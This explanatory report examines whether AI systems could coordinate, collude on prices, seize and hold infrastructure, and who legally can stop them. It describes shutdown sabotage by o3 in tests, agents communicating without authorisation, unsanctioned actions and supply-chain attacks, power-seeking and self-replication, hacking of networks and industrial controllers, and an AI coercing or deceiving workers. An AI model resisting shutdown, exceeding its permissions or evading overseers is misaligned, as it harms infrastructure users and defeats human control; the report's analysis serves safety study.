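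The same mathematics describes how atoms in a magnet line up. In this model, an agent chooses the majority option with probability ½[1 + tanh(*βm*)], where *m* is the majority's lead and *β* measures how strongly the majority influences each agent. If 60% of agents have chosen option A, *m* is 0.2. When *β* is 2, the next agent chooses A with a probability of about 69%, so the majority tends to grow. When *β* is 0.5, the probability is only 55%, so the majority tends to shrink.

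The pull toward agreement weakens in larger groups. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) reports that groups could reach agreement up to about 30 agents with Llama 3 70B and about 80 with GPT-4o. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents reached agreement even in a group of 1,000, the largest tested. These models are old, and more capable ones generally coordinated in larger groups, so current models may have higher limits. But the agents had no memory, no task and nothing at stake. De Marzo told Öz that the experiment shows a basic ingredient of coordination, not an ability to work together on complex tasks.

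Agents can reach agreement with much less information. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025), agents met in pairs and each chose a name from a list, with a reward if the names matched. Each agent remembered only its own recent meetings, yet whole groups settled on one name. A small minority that always chose a different name could later get the rest to adopt it. The reward makes the agreement less spontaneous than in De Marzo's experiment, but it also makes the experiment closer to real tasks in which agents benefit from matching one another.

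Agents may even be able to coordinate without exchanging messages. Two people who lose each other in a strange city might both go to the main railway station because it stands out. Researchers call such a choice a focal point. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) tested more than 20 models in games of this kind, including search-and-rescue scenarios, and found that they often did as well as people or better. Cutting the connection between two agents therefore doesn't prevent them from making the same choice.

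#### Prices that rise without an agreement

Coordination does more obvious harm when AI agents set prices. Suppose two sellers each earn 10 a day at a high price. One could undercut the other and earn 15 for a day, but the other would then cut its price too, and both would earn 6 a day from then on. Undercutting gains 5 once and loses 4 every day afterwards, so a seller that looks more than two days ahead does better by keeping its price high, even if neither seller has proposed a deal.

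In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this with agents based on the language model DeepSeek-R1. The agents were told to maximise profit over a longer or shorter period, but had no information about how demand worked.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one impatient | 10% |
| One with less data on past prices | 7% |
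| One language model, one simpler trial-and-error program | 2–8% |
| A larger and a smaller language model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Coordination was weaker when the algorithms differed in patience, data or type, and when there were five sellers instead of two. A difference in model size did not weaken it, because the larger model set the price and the smaller one followed. Two companies could therefore use models of different sizes and still end up with the same high prices.

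Prompts also affect how agents set prices. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) compared ordinary agents with agents whose prompts had been repeatedly revised to increase profit. The ordinary agents' prices were less stable, while the optimised agents learned to keep prices high. A company could get this result just by looking for the most profitable prompt. However, both studies used simplified, simulated markets, and people had given the agents the aim of making a profit.

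*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) also describes a case outside these simple games. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI was running in separate environments found an unauthorised way to communicate and worked together. Basu cautions in *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) that the outside investigation covered only a small part of the episode and relied heavily on AI agents that sometimes made mistakes. Even so, the episode is much stronger evidence that agents can work together than a thousand agents agreeing on a meaningless option.

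### What isolation, diversity and spare capacity achieve

Isolation limits how far a cascade can spread. During the Amazon outage, customers who kept copies of their data in other regions could still use those copies, though updates to and from Virginia arrived late. A trading pause isolates programs from one another for a few seconds, which is often long enough for people or slower programs to return to the market.

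But isolation can be less complete than it looks. Some customers of Redshift, another AWS database service, couldn't log in anywhere in the world for over an hour because the software relied on a function in Virginia. Isolating a system also cuts it off from help. When protection devices disconnected Spain from France during the Iberian blackout, they helped keep the disturbance out of the rest of Europe, but the peninsula lost its neighbours' support.

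Diversity works best against common-mode failure. Computers without CrowdStrike's software kept running in July 2024, and an airline that had split its check-in desks between two security products might have kept half of them open. But it is hard to know whether two systems are different enough to avoid failing together. *Feedback effects and changes in the diversity of trading strategies* (Zigrand, Shin and Beunza, 2011), a review for the British government, warns that trading programs that seem varied may behave alike under stress. Knight and Leveson (1986) had 27 programs written separately to the same specification and ran a million tests on them. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain, because different programmers had trouble with the same hard cases.

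Spare capacity gives people time to respond and keeps a local failure from spreading. If *n* identical lines share a load equally, they can survive the loss of one only if each normally runs at no more than (*n* − 1)/*n* of its capacity, or 67% for three lines. Grid operators similarly plan for the loss of any single large component. More remote assistants, or batteries in traffic signals, would have shortened the chain of failures in San Francisco. But spare equipment costs money even in years when nothing goes wrong, and a spare server with the same faulty file will crash too.

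### Why a cascade is not a takeover

During a cascade, people lose effective control because they can't respond before the next system fails. The damage can be enormous, and it may be no one's job to stop the cascade, since each operator is responsible for only one part.

A cascade lacks the independent aim that a machine-led takeover requires. People set the aims of the programs in the 2010 crash and the Amazon outage, such as selling contracts or keeping addresses up to date, and the combined result served none of them. Coordinated pricing comes closer to a takeover, because the agents may respond to one another in ways that keep prices high, but the owners set the profit target and can switch the agents off.

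Repairs can fail because the systems are complicated, but a cascade doesn't adapt to defeat a repair. After the outage, AWS disabled the planning program and the Enactors worldwide until it could correct the defect, and neither tried another way to change the addresses.

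## What would an AI system need to seize infrastructure and keep it?

Amazon's engineers could disable their faulty programs because they did nothing to stay on. To seize and keep a power grid or water supply, an AI system would need an aim that conflicts with people's wishes, access to the equipment, the skill to operate it, the ability to resist people's attempts to remove it, and a way to repair and supply the machinery. By late 2026, AI systems had come much closer to meeting some of these requirements than others.

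### An aim that conflicts with people's wishes

An AI system can have a harmful aim because somebody gave it one. In 2023 an anonymous user told an AI agent called ChaosGPT to destroy humanity. It looked up nuclear weapons and posted hostile messages on Twitter, but achieved nothing.

A more disputed argument is that harmless aims can lead to harmful ones. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a sufficiently advanced system with almost any goal would tend to protect itself and acquire resources, unless its designers took care to prevent this. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), where he also argued that high intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal, so a very capable system wouldn't necessarily come to share people's values.

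Suppose engineers tell an AI system to keep power cuts to a minimum. It can't prevent any if somebody switches it off, so staying on serves the goal. Controlling customers' car chargers would also help, and so would controlling anyone who might take the chargers away. The system would therefore have a reason to seek control even if nobody had built in a desire for it.

But trying to seize power can backfire. Suppose the system can do its job 90% of the time within its permissions, and 99% of the time if it also takes over machines it has no permission to use. If people catch and stop it in 20% of the cases where it tries this, its chance of success falls to 0.8 × 0.99, or about 79%, so it does better by keeping to its permissions. Taking the machines improves its chances only if the risk of being caught is below about 9%. If Omohundro is right, then, the same system might behave well under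 close supervision and badly without it, which makes good behaviour in a supervised trial less reassuring.

#### What the power-seeking theorem proves

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) gave the argument a mathematical form in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. Their model world has a finite number of states, each with a reward, and an agent that moves between states by choosing actions. They define the power of a state *s* as

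Power(*s*) = ((1 − *γ*) / *γ*) × average of [*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in state *s*, and *V*(*s*) is the largest total reward the agent can expect from there onwards. The number *γ*, between 0 and 1, measures the agent's patience. Delaying a reward by one step multiplies its value by *γ*. The average is over many possible ways of assigning rewards. A state therefore has a lot of power if an agent starting there could do well at many different goals.

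For example, an agent may have to choose between switching off, which leads to one final outcome, and staying on, which lets it pick any of three others. If the four outcomes get different rewards at random, switching off leads to the best one a quarter of the time, so a patient agent does better by staying on in the other 75% of cases. If staying on let it pick from 99 outcomes instead of three, it would do better by staying on in 99% of cases.

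The theorem generalises this. Suppose the final outcomes that one action leaves open include a copy of all those that another leaves open, and more. Then, if the agent is patient enough, at least as many of the ways to shuffle the rewards among the states favour the first action as favour the second.

This result is sound, but it covers only a narrow kind of agent, one that always makes the best possible choice and knows exactly how its world works. Trained AI systems do neither, and Turner has since warned that optimal behaviour is a poor guide to what they do. A later paper by Turner and Tadepalli (2022) drops the assumption of optimality, but its result still applies only to agents that designers could redirect towards many different outcomes.

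The theorem also counts goals as if they were chosen at random, which isn't how developers choose them. In the example with four outcomes, they could give "off" the highest reward whenever a person requests it, and the agent would switch off. The theorem doesn't show whether training reliably produces such a goal, which is an empirical question. "Power" in the theorem means having options, which is very different from taking a grid from its operators. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow examined agents with randomly chosen desires and found a bias towards keeping options open, but he thought it too weak to make catastrophe the default outcome.

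#### What models have done in tests

In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models maths problems and warned them that the computer would shut down partway through. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when told to allow it. Researchers at Google DeepMind repeated the experiment with instructions that clearly put the shutdown ahead of the task, and the sabotage stopped. The sabotage resembles what Omohundro predicted, since a model that is off can't finish the problems, but the models had apparently been resolving a conflict between two instructions.

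Newer cases have involved real targets. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed in 2026 that agents in one of its routine cyber tests had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". It later investigated why Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, had pursued a supply-chain attack, which tampers with software that other people rely on. AISI also found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted such attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use.

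AI systems therefore already act against people's wishes, but in these cases they seem to have been using forbidden or unforeseen means to do tasks that people had set. None of the cases shows that a system had an aim of its own that outlasted the task. Even so, they make it harder to assume that a capable system will stay within its permissions just because its task is harmless.

### Access to the equipment

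Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, offer the best-known reply to these fears in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that people can limit an AI system's power to change the world even as its capabilities grow. Organisations adopt new technology slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous, so an AI system has to work reliably in minor roles before anyone gives it a major one. A system that grabbed resources to complete a trivial errand would fail at this stage. For the remaining risk, they recommend familiar measures such as narrow permissions, audits and fail-safes.

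The electricity industry fits this account well, since its machine-learning models mostly forecast and advise. Robotaxis fit it too, since California could bar Waymo from its freeways within a week of an incident. The American military fits less well, because it valued speed over caution when it used Maven in Iran.

The argument's larger gap is that it mainly concerns access that people grant. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations in summer 2026. Most of the models got in by basic means. No organisation had decided to adopt them for that purpose, so slow adoption offered no protection. Narayanan and Kapoor's fail-safes would still help, but only on equipment whose owners have installed them.

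Many owners have not secured their equipment. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) describes industrial controllers that outsiders can still reach. A group that American agencies believe to be linked to Iran has been attacking such controllers in water systems, energy and government facilities since at least March 2026. In November Britain's cybersecurity agency, the NCSC, blamed "tech on the cheap" in *Cyber chief* for leaving organisations exposed to AI that can find old weaknesses. An opinion piece in Enlit World, an energy industry outlet, claims that energy companies are connecting AI systems to critical equipment without isolating them or fitting an emergency stop. It gives no figures, so it's hard to know how common this is.

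An AI system that reached one controller would still have reached only a small part of the infrastructure. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, each with its own equipment. A human team that needed a week to break into each one would take about 960 years to get through them all. A thousand copies of an AI system working at the same pace could do it in under a year. The labour of attacking so many separate systems used to protect them, and copying removes much of that labour, although people would have plenty of time to notice an attack that took nearly a year.

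A few points of access reach much further. A company that can update every inverter or robotaxi it has sold has access to all of them, and an intruder in its network might get the same access. But even the largest of these companies controls only part of one country's equipment. AI systems can therefore get access to a good deal of infrastructure, but no single point of access would give them control of a whole grid.

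### The skill to use it

#### Breaking into a company network

AISI measures hacking ability with cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model tries to take over by itself. AISI reports that in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an easier range, a small and weakly defended company network, and that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

The institute then spent five months working with the security firm SpecterOps to build Zero Energy, a much harder range with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models took over the network in every completed run, while OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, taking a median of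 15.4 hours at a cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, but took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, that no security team was watching, and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The disabled safeguards matter most for judging what an ordinary customer could do with the public version. For a takeover, the lack of a security team matters much more, because a real intruder has to avoid detection for those 15 hours. The head start makes it hard to tell how often the models would have succeeded from outside.

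AISI considers the results consistent with OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can reach this level by carrying out novel attacks on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. At least the earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, still could not do some tasks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that it solved none of the "Elite" challenges on one set of real software and hardware, though it solved 39% of the "Hard" ones, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

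#### Why a water plant is different

AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) makes clear that Zero Energy is an office network. An intruder in an office network mostly wants information, and an account with enough permissions can open nearly all of it. Operational technology, by contrast, consists of the computers and controllers that run physical equipment such as pumps, breakers and turbines. An intruder there may find that a valve's position is a number in a list. The number doesn't show which pipe the valve is on or what happens downstream if it closes. Two plants may also use the same model of controller in completely different ways.

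The equipment itself also limits what an intruder can do. A relief valve opens when the pressure is too high, and a protective relay trips when the current is too high, whatever commands the control computer sends. Staff can often operate pumps and breakers by hand. Old controllers may also stop working when they receive unexpected messages, so an intruder that is still exploring the system can accidentally shut down the process it is trying to control.

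Infrastructure is much easier to stop than to run. One wrong command can cause a blackout, but keeping a grid at 50 Hz for a month takes millions of correct ones. When criminals attacked Colonial Pipeline's business network in 2021, the company shut down its fuel pipeline for several days as a precaution. The criminals got a ransom, but they never operated the pipeline. To keep control of a grid, an AI system would have to run it well, particularly because its own computers would need the electricity.

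#### Tests on industrial systems

Several organisations have tested AI on industrial systems. AISI built a cyber range with a simulated industrial control system (*Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*). The consulting firm Booz Allen used an isolated laboratory with physical equipment (Townsend, 2026, *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*). Researchers at the security company Forescout had Claude adapt an existing attack on one model of industrial controller to work on another (Kovacs, 2026, *Porting a PLC Exploit With AI Takes Hours and Hundreds of Dollars*).

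The largest set of tests comes from Frenos, another security company. *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026), an article on the news site Axios, is based on its study. Frenos gave ten unnamed models information about possible targets and had them work out the steps of an attack. The models made 2,520 attempts at a complete plan.

| Who ran the test | Target | Result | What the test left out |
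|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Simulated industrial control system | A newer version of Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, the first model to do so | Active defenders |
| Booz Allen | Physical equipment in a laboratory | Models met every objective in eight scenarios and moved equipment within minutes | A working plant and its staff |
| Frenos | Descriptions of industrial sites | Three of ten models produced a working plan in about 90% of attempts | Carrying out the plan |
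| Forescout | One controller | The attack took hours to adapt, and the device ended up unusable | The process the controller would run |

The AISI result comes from *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. It predates GPT-6.2 Astra, so the best current models may do better.

Frenos's 90% measures successful plans, not attacks. Results also varied widely between models. Three others that Frenos ranked among the most advanced succeeded in only 18% to 32% of attempts, and the best American model with downloadable weights in 5%. Frenos used fairly simple software to guide the models, however, and better software might have raised the scores. Booz Allen's test most closely resembles a real attack, but the firm sells cyber defences and has a commercial interest in alarming results. Forescout's test left the researchers with a broken device, which may satisfy a saboteur but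 is useless to anyone who wants to keep the equipment running.

People are already using AI in real attacks of this kind. Dragos, an industrial security company, mentions an AI-assisted intrusion into a Mexican water utility. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* (2026), American agencies warned in August 2026 that attackers were using AI against Siemens controllers, which many water and energy companies have. People chose the targets, so these are cases of human capture or attempts at it, but they show that AI can supply some of the know-how that industrial attackers used to lack.

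Skill has changed the fastest of the five requirements. Within eight months, models went from sometimes compromising a weakly defended office network to always compromising a hardened one. They can also disrupt industrial equipment in a laboratory. Nobody has shown a model operating a seized power plant or water system for weeks, which a lasting takeover would require.

### Holding on against countermeasures

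Once people notice that an AI system has taken over some equipment, they can disconnect the equipment from the network, restore clean software, run the equipment by hand or cut the power to the computers the AI system runs on. To keep control, the system would have to withstand all of these responses.

People may be slow to notice an intrusion. The American cybersecurity agency CISA had its own experts attack two critical infrastructure organisations as an exercise. At one of them, according to Security Affairs' *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs*, the experts reached every sensitive business system they had targeted without anyone noticing, which they checked by reading the security staff's emails. The other organisation contained the first intrusion quickly, but eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* notes that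 other routes remained open to an intruder who already had a foothold.

How well defenders would do against an AI system is much less certain. AISI wrote in 2026 that its ranges lacked active defenders and penalties for setting off alarms, both of which it regards as features of well-defended networks. Booz Allen tested countermeasures against autonomous attackers and says they cut the attackers' success by more than 95%, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen Report Finds AI Model Can Run Full Intrusion Unaided*. But Booz Allen sells such products, and the result may not hold up. Dave Chismon of the NCSC argues that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. Martin adds that, as of September, nobody had observed a rise in attacks to match the record pace at which software makers were fixing flaws.

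#### Going back to manual

People can regain control of physical equipment by operating it by hand, an advantage they don't have in an office network. In December 2015, hackers opened breakers at Ukrainian electricity companies and cut off about 225,000 customers. The hackers still had the control software, but crews drove to the substations, took the breakers off software control and restored power by hand within hours. The companies' control systems took months to recover.

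Crews can restore power by hand before the intruder is removed only where the hand controls and the crews still exist. A country that had got rid of both would have to remove the intruder first, and the intruder could spread in the meantime. An AI system could also make people reluctant to act, for example by threatening to damage equipment that takes years to replace.

#### Copies on other computers

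Switching off the computer that runs an AI system doesn't get rid of the system if there is a copy elsewhere. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, is one terabyte and takes about 2.2 hours to copy at a gigabit per second. The copy could then run on a single server with eight large AI chips, which draws around 10 kilowatts.

So copying a model isn't slow, and finding a server to run the copy isn't especially hard. But somebody owns that server and pays its electricity bill, and a thousand servers are much harder to hide than one. In April 2025, AISI published RepliBench, a benchmark of the abilities a model would need to copy itself. The best models at the time could do many of the separate steps but had trouble with some of the practical ones, such as passing identity checks to rent computers. Current models are far more capable.

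A company that runs a model on its own servers can at least switch off the original, but it can't recall a model whose weights anyone may download. AISI found in 2026 that the best downloadable models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If this gap persists, models with the abilities of GPT-6.2 Astra could be on private computers by mid-2027.

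An AI system might survive for a long time somewhere on the internet. Holding a power grid would be much harder, because people know exactly which equipment to reclaim and can physically reach it. No test has shown a model keeping control of physical equipment against a determined human effort to take it back.

### Repairs, fuel, parts and chips

Mainzer points out that even a superintelligence would be subject to the laws of logic, mathematics and physics. He uses this to argue for basic research and doesn't claim that the laws alone will keep people safe. They leave ample room for a machine to seize infrastructure, since people have seized power stations with brains that run on about 20 watts. Logic also limits whoever supervises the machine, because computer scientists have proved that no general procedure can establish, for every possible program, whether it will ever do some forbidden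 thing.

The point is much stronger when it comes to physical upkeep. However intelligent it is, software can't lift a transformer, and a grid needs people for a surprising number of jobs. In spring 2020, New York's grid operator had some of its control room staff live on site for weeks so that they wouldn't catch COVID-19. Nobody has tried running a national grid without any human labour, so these times are rough judgements based on how the plants work:

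| Type of plant | How long it might run without people | What would probably stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | Hours to days | Nobody moves coal from the stockpile or clears the ash |
| Nuclear | Days to months | The reactor shuts down automatically after a fault, and nobody restarts it |
| Gas | Days to weeks | Faults in the plant or in the pipelines that supply it |
| Hydroelectric | Weeks to months | Debris in the water intakes, or a mechanical fault |
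| Wind and solar | Months to years, with falling output | Breakdowns, and the loss of the grid around them |

Without repair crews, power lines could fail before the last of the power plants do. Suppose a grid has 1,000 major lines, and each suffers damage that needs a crew once every ten years. That makes 100 repairs a year, or about two a week. After a month without crews, eight or nine lines would be out of service, far more than the single loss that operators plan for. Large areas would probably lose power within weeks, and a bad storm could cause this within a day.

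An AI system in charge of the grid could keep it running considerably longer by cutting off most customers. If it needed only 5% of the usual electricity for its own computers, it could leave most of the lines idle and use them as spares. Such a grid might last for months, but not for decades.

#### What robots can do

Robots already do parts of this work. Drones inspect power lines, four-legged robots patrol substations, and machines in China connect live wires on local power networks, with a human crew nearby. Outside the electricity industry, humanoid robots made by the company Figure spent months in 2025 loading metal parts at a BMW factory in South Carolina.

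These are regular tasks in places that people have prepared. A repair after a storm may mean clearing a road, finding the damage, improvising with whatever parts are on the lorry and climbing a tower in the wind. Replacing a large transformer means moving 200 tonnes or more by road, and by 2025 the wait for a new one was often over two years. To do without people entirely, robots would have to maintain the grid, the factories that make spare parts and one another.

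#### How long the chips would last

Chips would probably outlast an unattended grid. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips in 2024, it recorded roughly 200 interruptions from faulty chips or their memory in 54 days. That is equivalent to about 1.2% of the chips, or about 8% a year. If every fault had permanently disabled a chip and nobody had replaced any, more than a quarter of the chips would have been lost after four years at that rate. Many of the faults were probably temporary, so the chips might last longer.

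Making new chips is far harder. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Each machine has over 100,000 parts, from suppliers in many countries. An AI system that took over a chip factory would also need those suppliers, the mines that provide their raw materials and the ships that carry the materials and parts.

An AI system could reduce its needs by retreating to a smaller site. A 10-megawatt data centre with nearly 1,000 servers would need between one and two square kilometres of solar panels in a sunny region, plus batteries for the night. It could run for years with few repairs. But the AI system would have given up the infrastructure it was supposed to keep, and everyone would know where its computers were.

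#### Getting people to do the work

The best objection to this argument is that an AI system may not have to replace human workers. Power station staff would have good reason to keep working after a takeover, because their families need electricity. The system could also pay them, deceive them about who was giving the orders, or threaten to cut off their town's power. Human conquerors have seldom replaced all the local engineers who ran services such as waterworks.

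But when an AI system relies on workers, they can resist it by striking, working slowly or sabotaging equipment. Machines can't yet maintain infrastructure by themselves. An AI system could have people do this work for as long as they didn't know what was happening or didn't dare refuse, and it would need them less with every advance in robotics.

### Five hurdles or one?

A takeover has to meet five requirements at once, but how unlikely that makes it depends on the chance of meeting each one and on whether those chances are independent. As an illustration, if each had a 50% chance of being met by some date, and the chances were independent, the probability of all five would be 0.5⁵, or about 3%.

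The requirements may not be independent, though. Suppose they all hinge on one shared factor, such as how capable AI becomes in general. If it becomes very capable, each requirement has a 90% chance of being met. Otherwise, each has a 10% chance. If these two cases are equally likely, each requirement still has a 50% chance overall, but the probability of all five is

½ × 0.9⁵ + ½ × 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.295

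or about 30%, nearly ten times as high. The same five estimates of 50% can therefore support very different conclusions.

A shared factor also changes what people should learn from a test. If a test shows that one requirement has been met, the chance that all five are met rises from 3% to about 6% when the requirements are independent, but from 30% to about 59% when they share the factor. With a shared factor, better hacking would also be a sign of progress in robotics and evasion. This is somewhat plausible because more capable models can help design robots, but better hacking would not shorten the two-year wait for an electrical transformer.

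The requirements can also work against one another. An early failed attempt might lead people to disconnect equipment and bring back manual controls, which would make it harder for the next system to gain access and keep control. If each of five requirements has a 50% chance of being met, the chance that all five are met can be anywhere from zero to 50%, depending on how they are related.

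## Who has the legal and practical power to overrule the machines?

People need both legal authority and practical means to stop a machine, and these often belong to different parties. A police officer may have the authority to order a driverless car out of a junction but no way to make it move. An engineer at a company that makes solar inverters may be able to switch off a million of them without being legally entitled to.

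The table compares a robotaxi such as Waymo's with the inverter of a home solar system. Details differ between countries and contracts.

| Who | Right to stop a robotaxi | Means | Right to switch off a home inverter | Means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | Can end the ride | A button, after which the software picks a place to stop | Owns it | A switch on the wall |
| Operator | Runs the service and can suspend it | Commands and updates for the whole fleet | The grid company sets conditions for connection | Often none, short of cutting off the street |
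| Manufacturer | Must correct safety defects | Updates, if it supplies the driving software | Whatever the customer agreed to, usually maintenance | Often an internet connection to every inverter it has sold |
| Regulator | Can suspend permits or order recalls | Orders to the company | Can set technical rules and ban products | Orders to companies |
| Police | Can direct traffic and remove cars | Hand signals, a phone line to the company, a tow truck | Only in special circumstances | The switch on the wall |

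The company that operates a robotaxi has both the legal right and the technical means to stop it, and almost everyone else has to act through that company. California could bar Waymo from its freeways because Waymo complied and could communicate with its cars. When Baidu's robotaxis stopped in Wuhan, the company had the right to move them but had apparently lost contact with them. With inverters, the manufacturer has the most extensive remote access, although it doesn't own the devices and isn't responsible for the grid.

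### Direct and indirect control

In *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, Firlej and Taeihagh (2020) used public documents from 2012 to 2018 to examine what American officials meant in practice by human control of weapons and vehicles. They distinguished direct control, in which a person acts on the machine while it is working, from indirect control, in which people shape its behaviour beforehand.

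| Type | Form | How it works | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Human in the loop | A person is active throughout, like an ordinary driver | A qualified person |
| Direct | Human on the loop | The machine acts, and a person can override it | A manual override and somebody ready to use it |
| Direct | Remote control | A person operates or overrides the machine from a distance | A two-way link and information about the machine |
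| Indirect | Design control as default | The machine acts within limits that its designers have tested | Testing, data recording and compliance with the law |
| Indirect | Control by "ethical code" | Developers decide in advance how the machine should act when a crash is unavoidable | The same, plus ethical guidelines for developers |

By 2018, American states differed in the human control they required over autonomous cars. Illinois and Connecticut required a driver in the seat, ready to take over. California accepted a remote operator, while Florida and Arizona required no human driver in the car. Firlej and Taeihagh conclude that the states cared mainly about safety and saw the human driver as a temporary backup. If so, the demand for direct control is likely to fade as regulators come to trust the software.

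The typology helps to establish what kind of control a rule demands, but not who must have it. The person with the override could be a passenger, an employee or a supplier in another country. Remote updates also blur the two types. Firlej and Taeihagh treat design as something people settle before the machine operates, but a company can now redesign a car's behaviour between trips. Waymo's remote assistants also don't fit the typology well, because they have a two-way link to the car but can't override it.

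### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is unusually explicit in requiring direct human control of civil machines. Article 14, whose current text appears in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires companies that supply "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Supervisors must be able to understand the system's limits, detect malfunctions, and interpret, disregard or reverse its output. They must also be able to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or something similar that brings it to a safe state. Another article requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

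These rules will not apply until 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. A 2026 amendment postponed both dates, partly because the technical standards that would help companies comply were late. By October the standards bodies had published one, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

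Article 14 will also cover only some of the AI systems used in infrastructure. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's briefing on the Commission's draft guidelines, lists three conditions. The AI must be a "safety component", it must help to run a service such as road traffic or the electricity supply, and the authorities must have designated the organisation using it as critical. Systems already in use before December 2027 are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but public authorities must bring theirs into line by August 2030.

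The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* classifies software that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights as high-risk, so a real city like the one with the rejected command might eventually get a stop button. Software that forecasts electricity demand is not high-risk, nor is software that warns a control room of a coming outage, because an operator decides how to respond. The Commission also excludes AI that forecasts imbalances on the grid every 15 minutes, although it acknowledges that a malfunction could affect the grid's stability.

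These exclusions are hard to reconcile with Article 14, which warns supervisors about automation bias, particularly in systems that only give information or recommendations, as many AI tools in control rooms do. The boundary is also hard to apply. A program that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about shutdowns is high-risk, but one that detects anomalies for an operator to check is not.

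Article 14 normally requires at least two people to confirm an identification made by a remote biometric system, such as one that recognises faces in a crowd. For infrastructure, it sets no response time or minimum number of supervisors, and requires only what is "appropriate and proportionate". It also doesn't require operators to keep another way of running the service, so a water company could have a working stop button but be afraid to use it because that might interrupt the supply.

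Cars come under separate law. According to Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER XIII*, the AI Act's final provisions amend the EU's vehicle-safety laws. The Commission must take requirements such as human oversight into account when it writes new technical rules for vehicles, but Article 14 doesn't apply to vehicles directly.

### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* specifies who may stop a self-driving car. Ministers can suspend or withdraw the authorisation that lets a vehicle drive itself, and companies need a licence to run cars with nobody in charge on board. An officer who could order a human driver to stop may give the same order to an automated car, but only by a communication that its equipment "could reasonably be expected to receive and react to", so the police power depends on what the manufacturer has built in. The government can require suitable equipment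 before it authorises a car, and that requirement may matter more than the power to order a stop.

Police and vehicle examiners may also seize a car that is causing danger or inconvenience. They can't use this power until ministers have made regulations about what happens to the car afterwards.

The Act has come into force slowly. Only its general provisions applied in August 2025 (Wright, Argo and Machin, 2025, *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on*). The permit scheme for driverless passenger services opened on 15 May 2026, but no operator in London had completed the scheme's first stage by early September (Popa, 2026, *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*). Uber and the British software company Wayve began carrying paying passengers in September under the older private hire rules, which require a licensed driver who stays ready to intervene and is legally responsible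 for the whole journey.

City authorities have less power than the national government. The London Assembly's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) explains that Transport for London (TfL), the city's transport authority, has no say over tests of self-driving cars on its roads. The government grants permits for passenger services, though it needs TfL's consent. The Assembly's transport committee wants TfL to license these services itself, as it does ordinary taxis. Its case is strong, because TfL must decide whether to consent before a service starts, when it can only guess how the cars will affect buses and fire engines.

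### United Nations and American vehicle rules

The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a United Nations treaty from 1968, requires every moving vehicle to have a driver who can control it, and that driver used to have to be human. An amendment in 2016 accepted automated systems that the driver could override or switch off. Since July 2022, a further amendment has let countries treat an automated driving system as meeting the driver requirement if it complies with their own laws. Each country can therefore decide whether a human must be able to override the system.

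UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers cars that drive themselves on motorways, now at up to 130 km/h. The driver must be able to take over by using the steering wheel or the pedals. If the car signals the driver to take over and the driver does not respond, it must stop itself.

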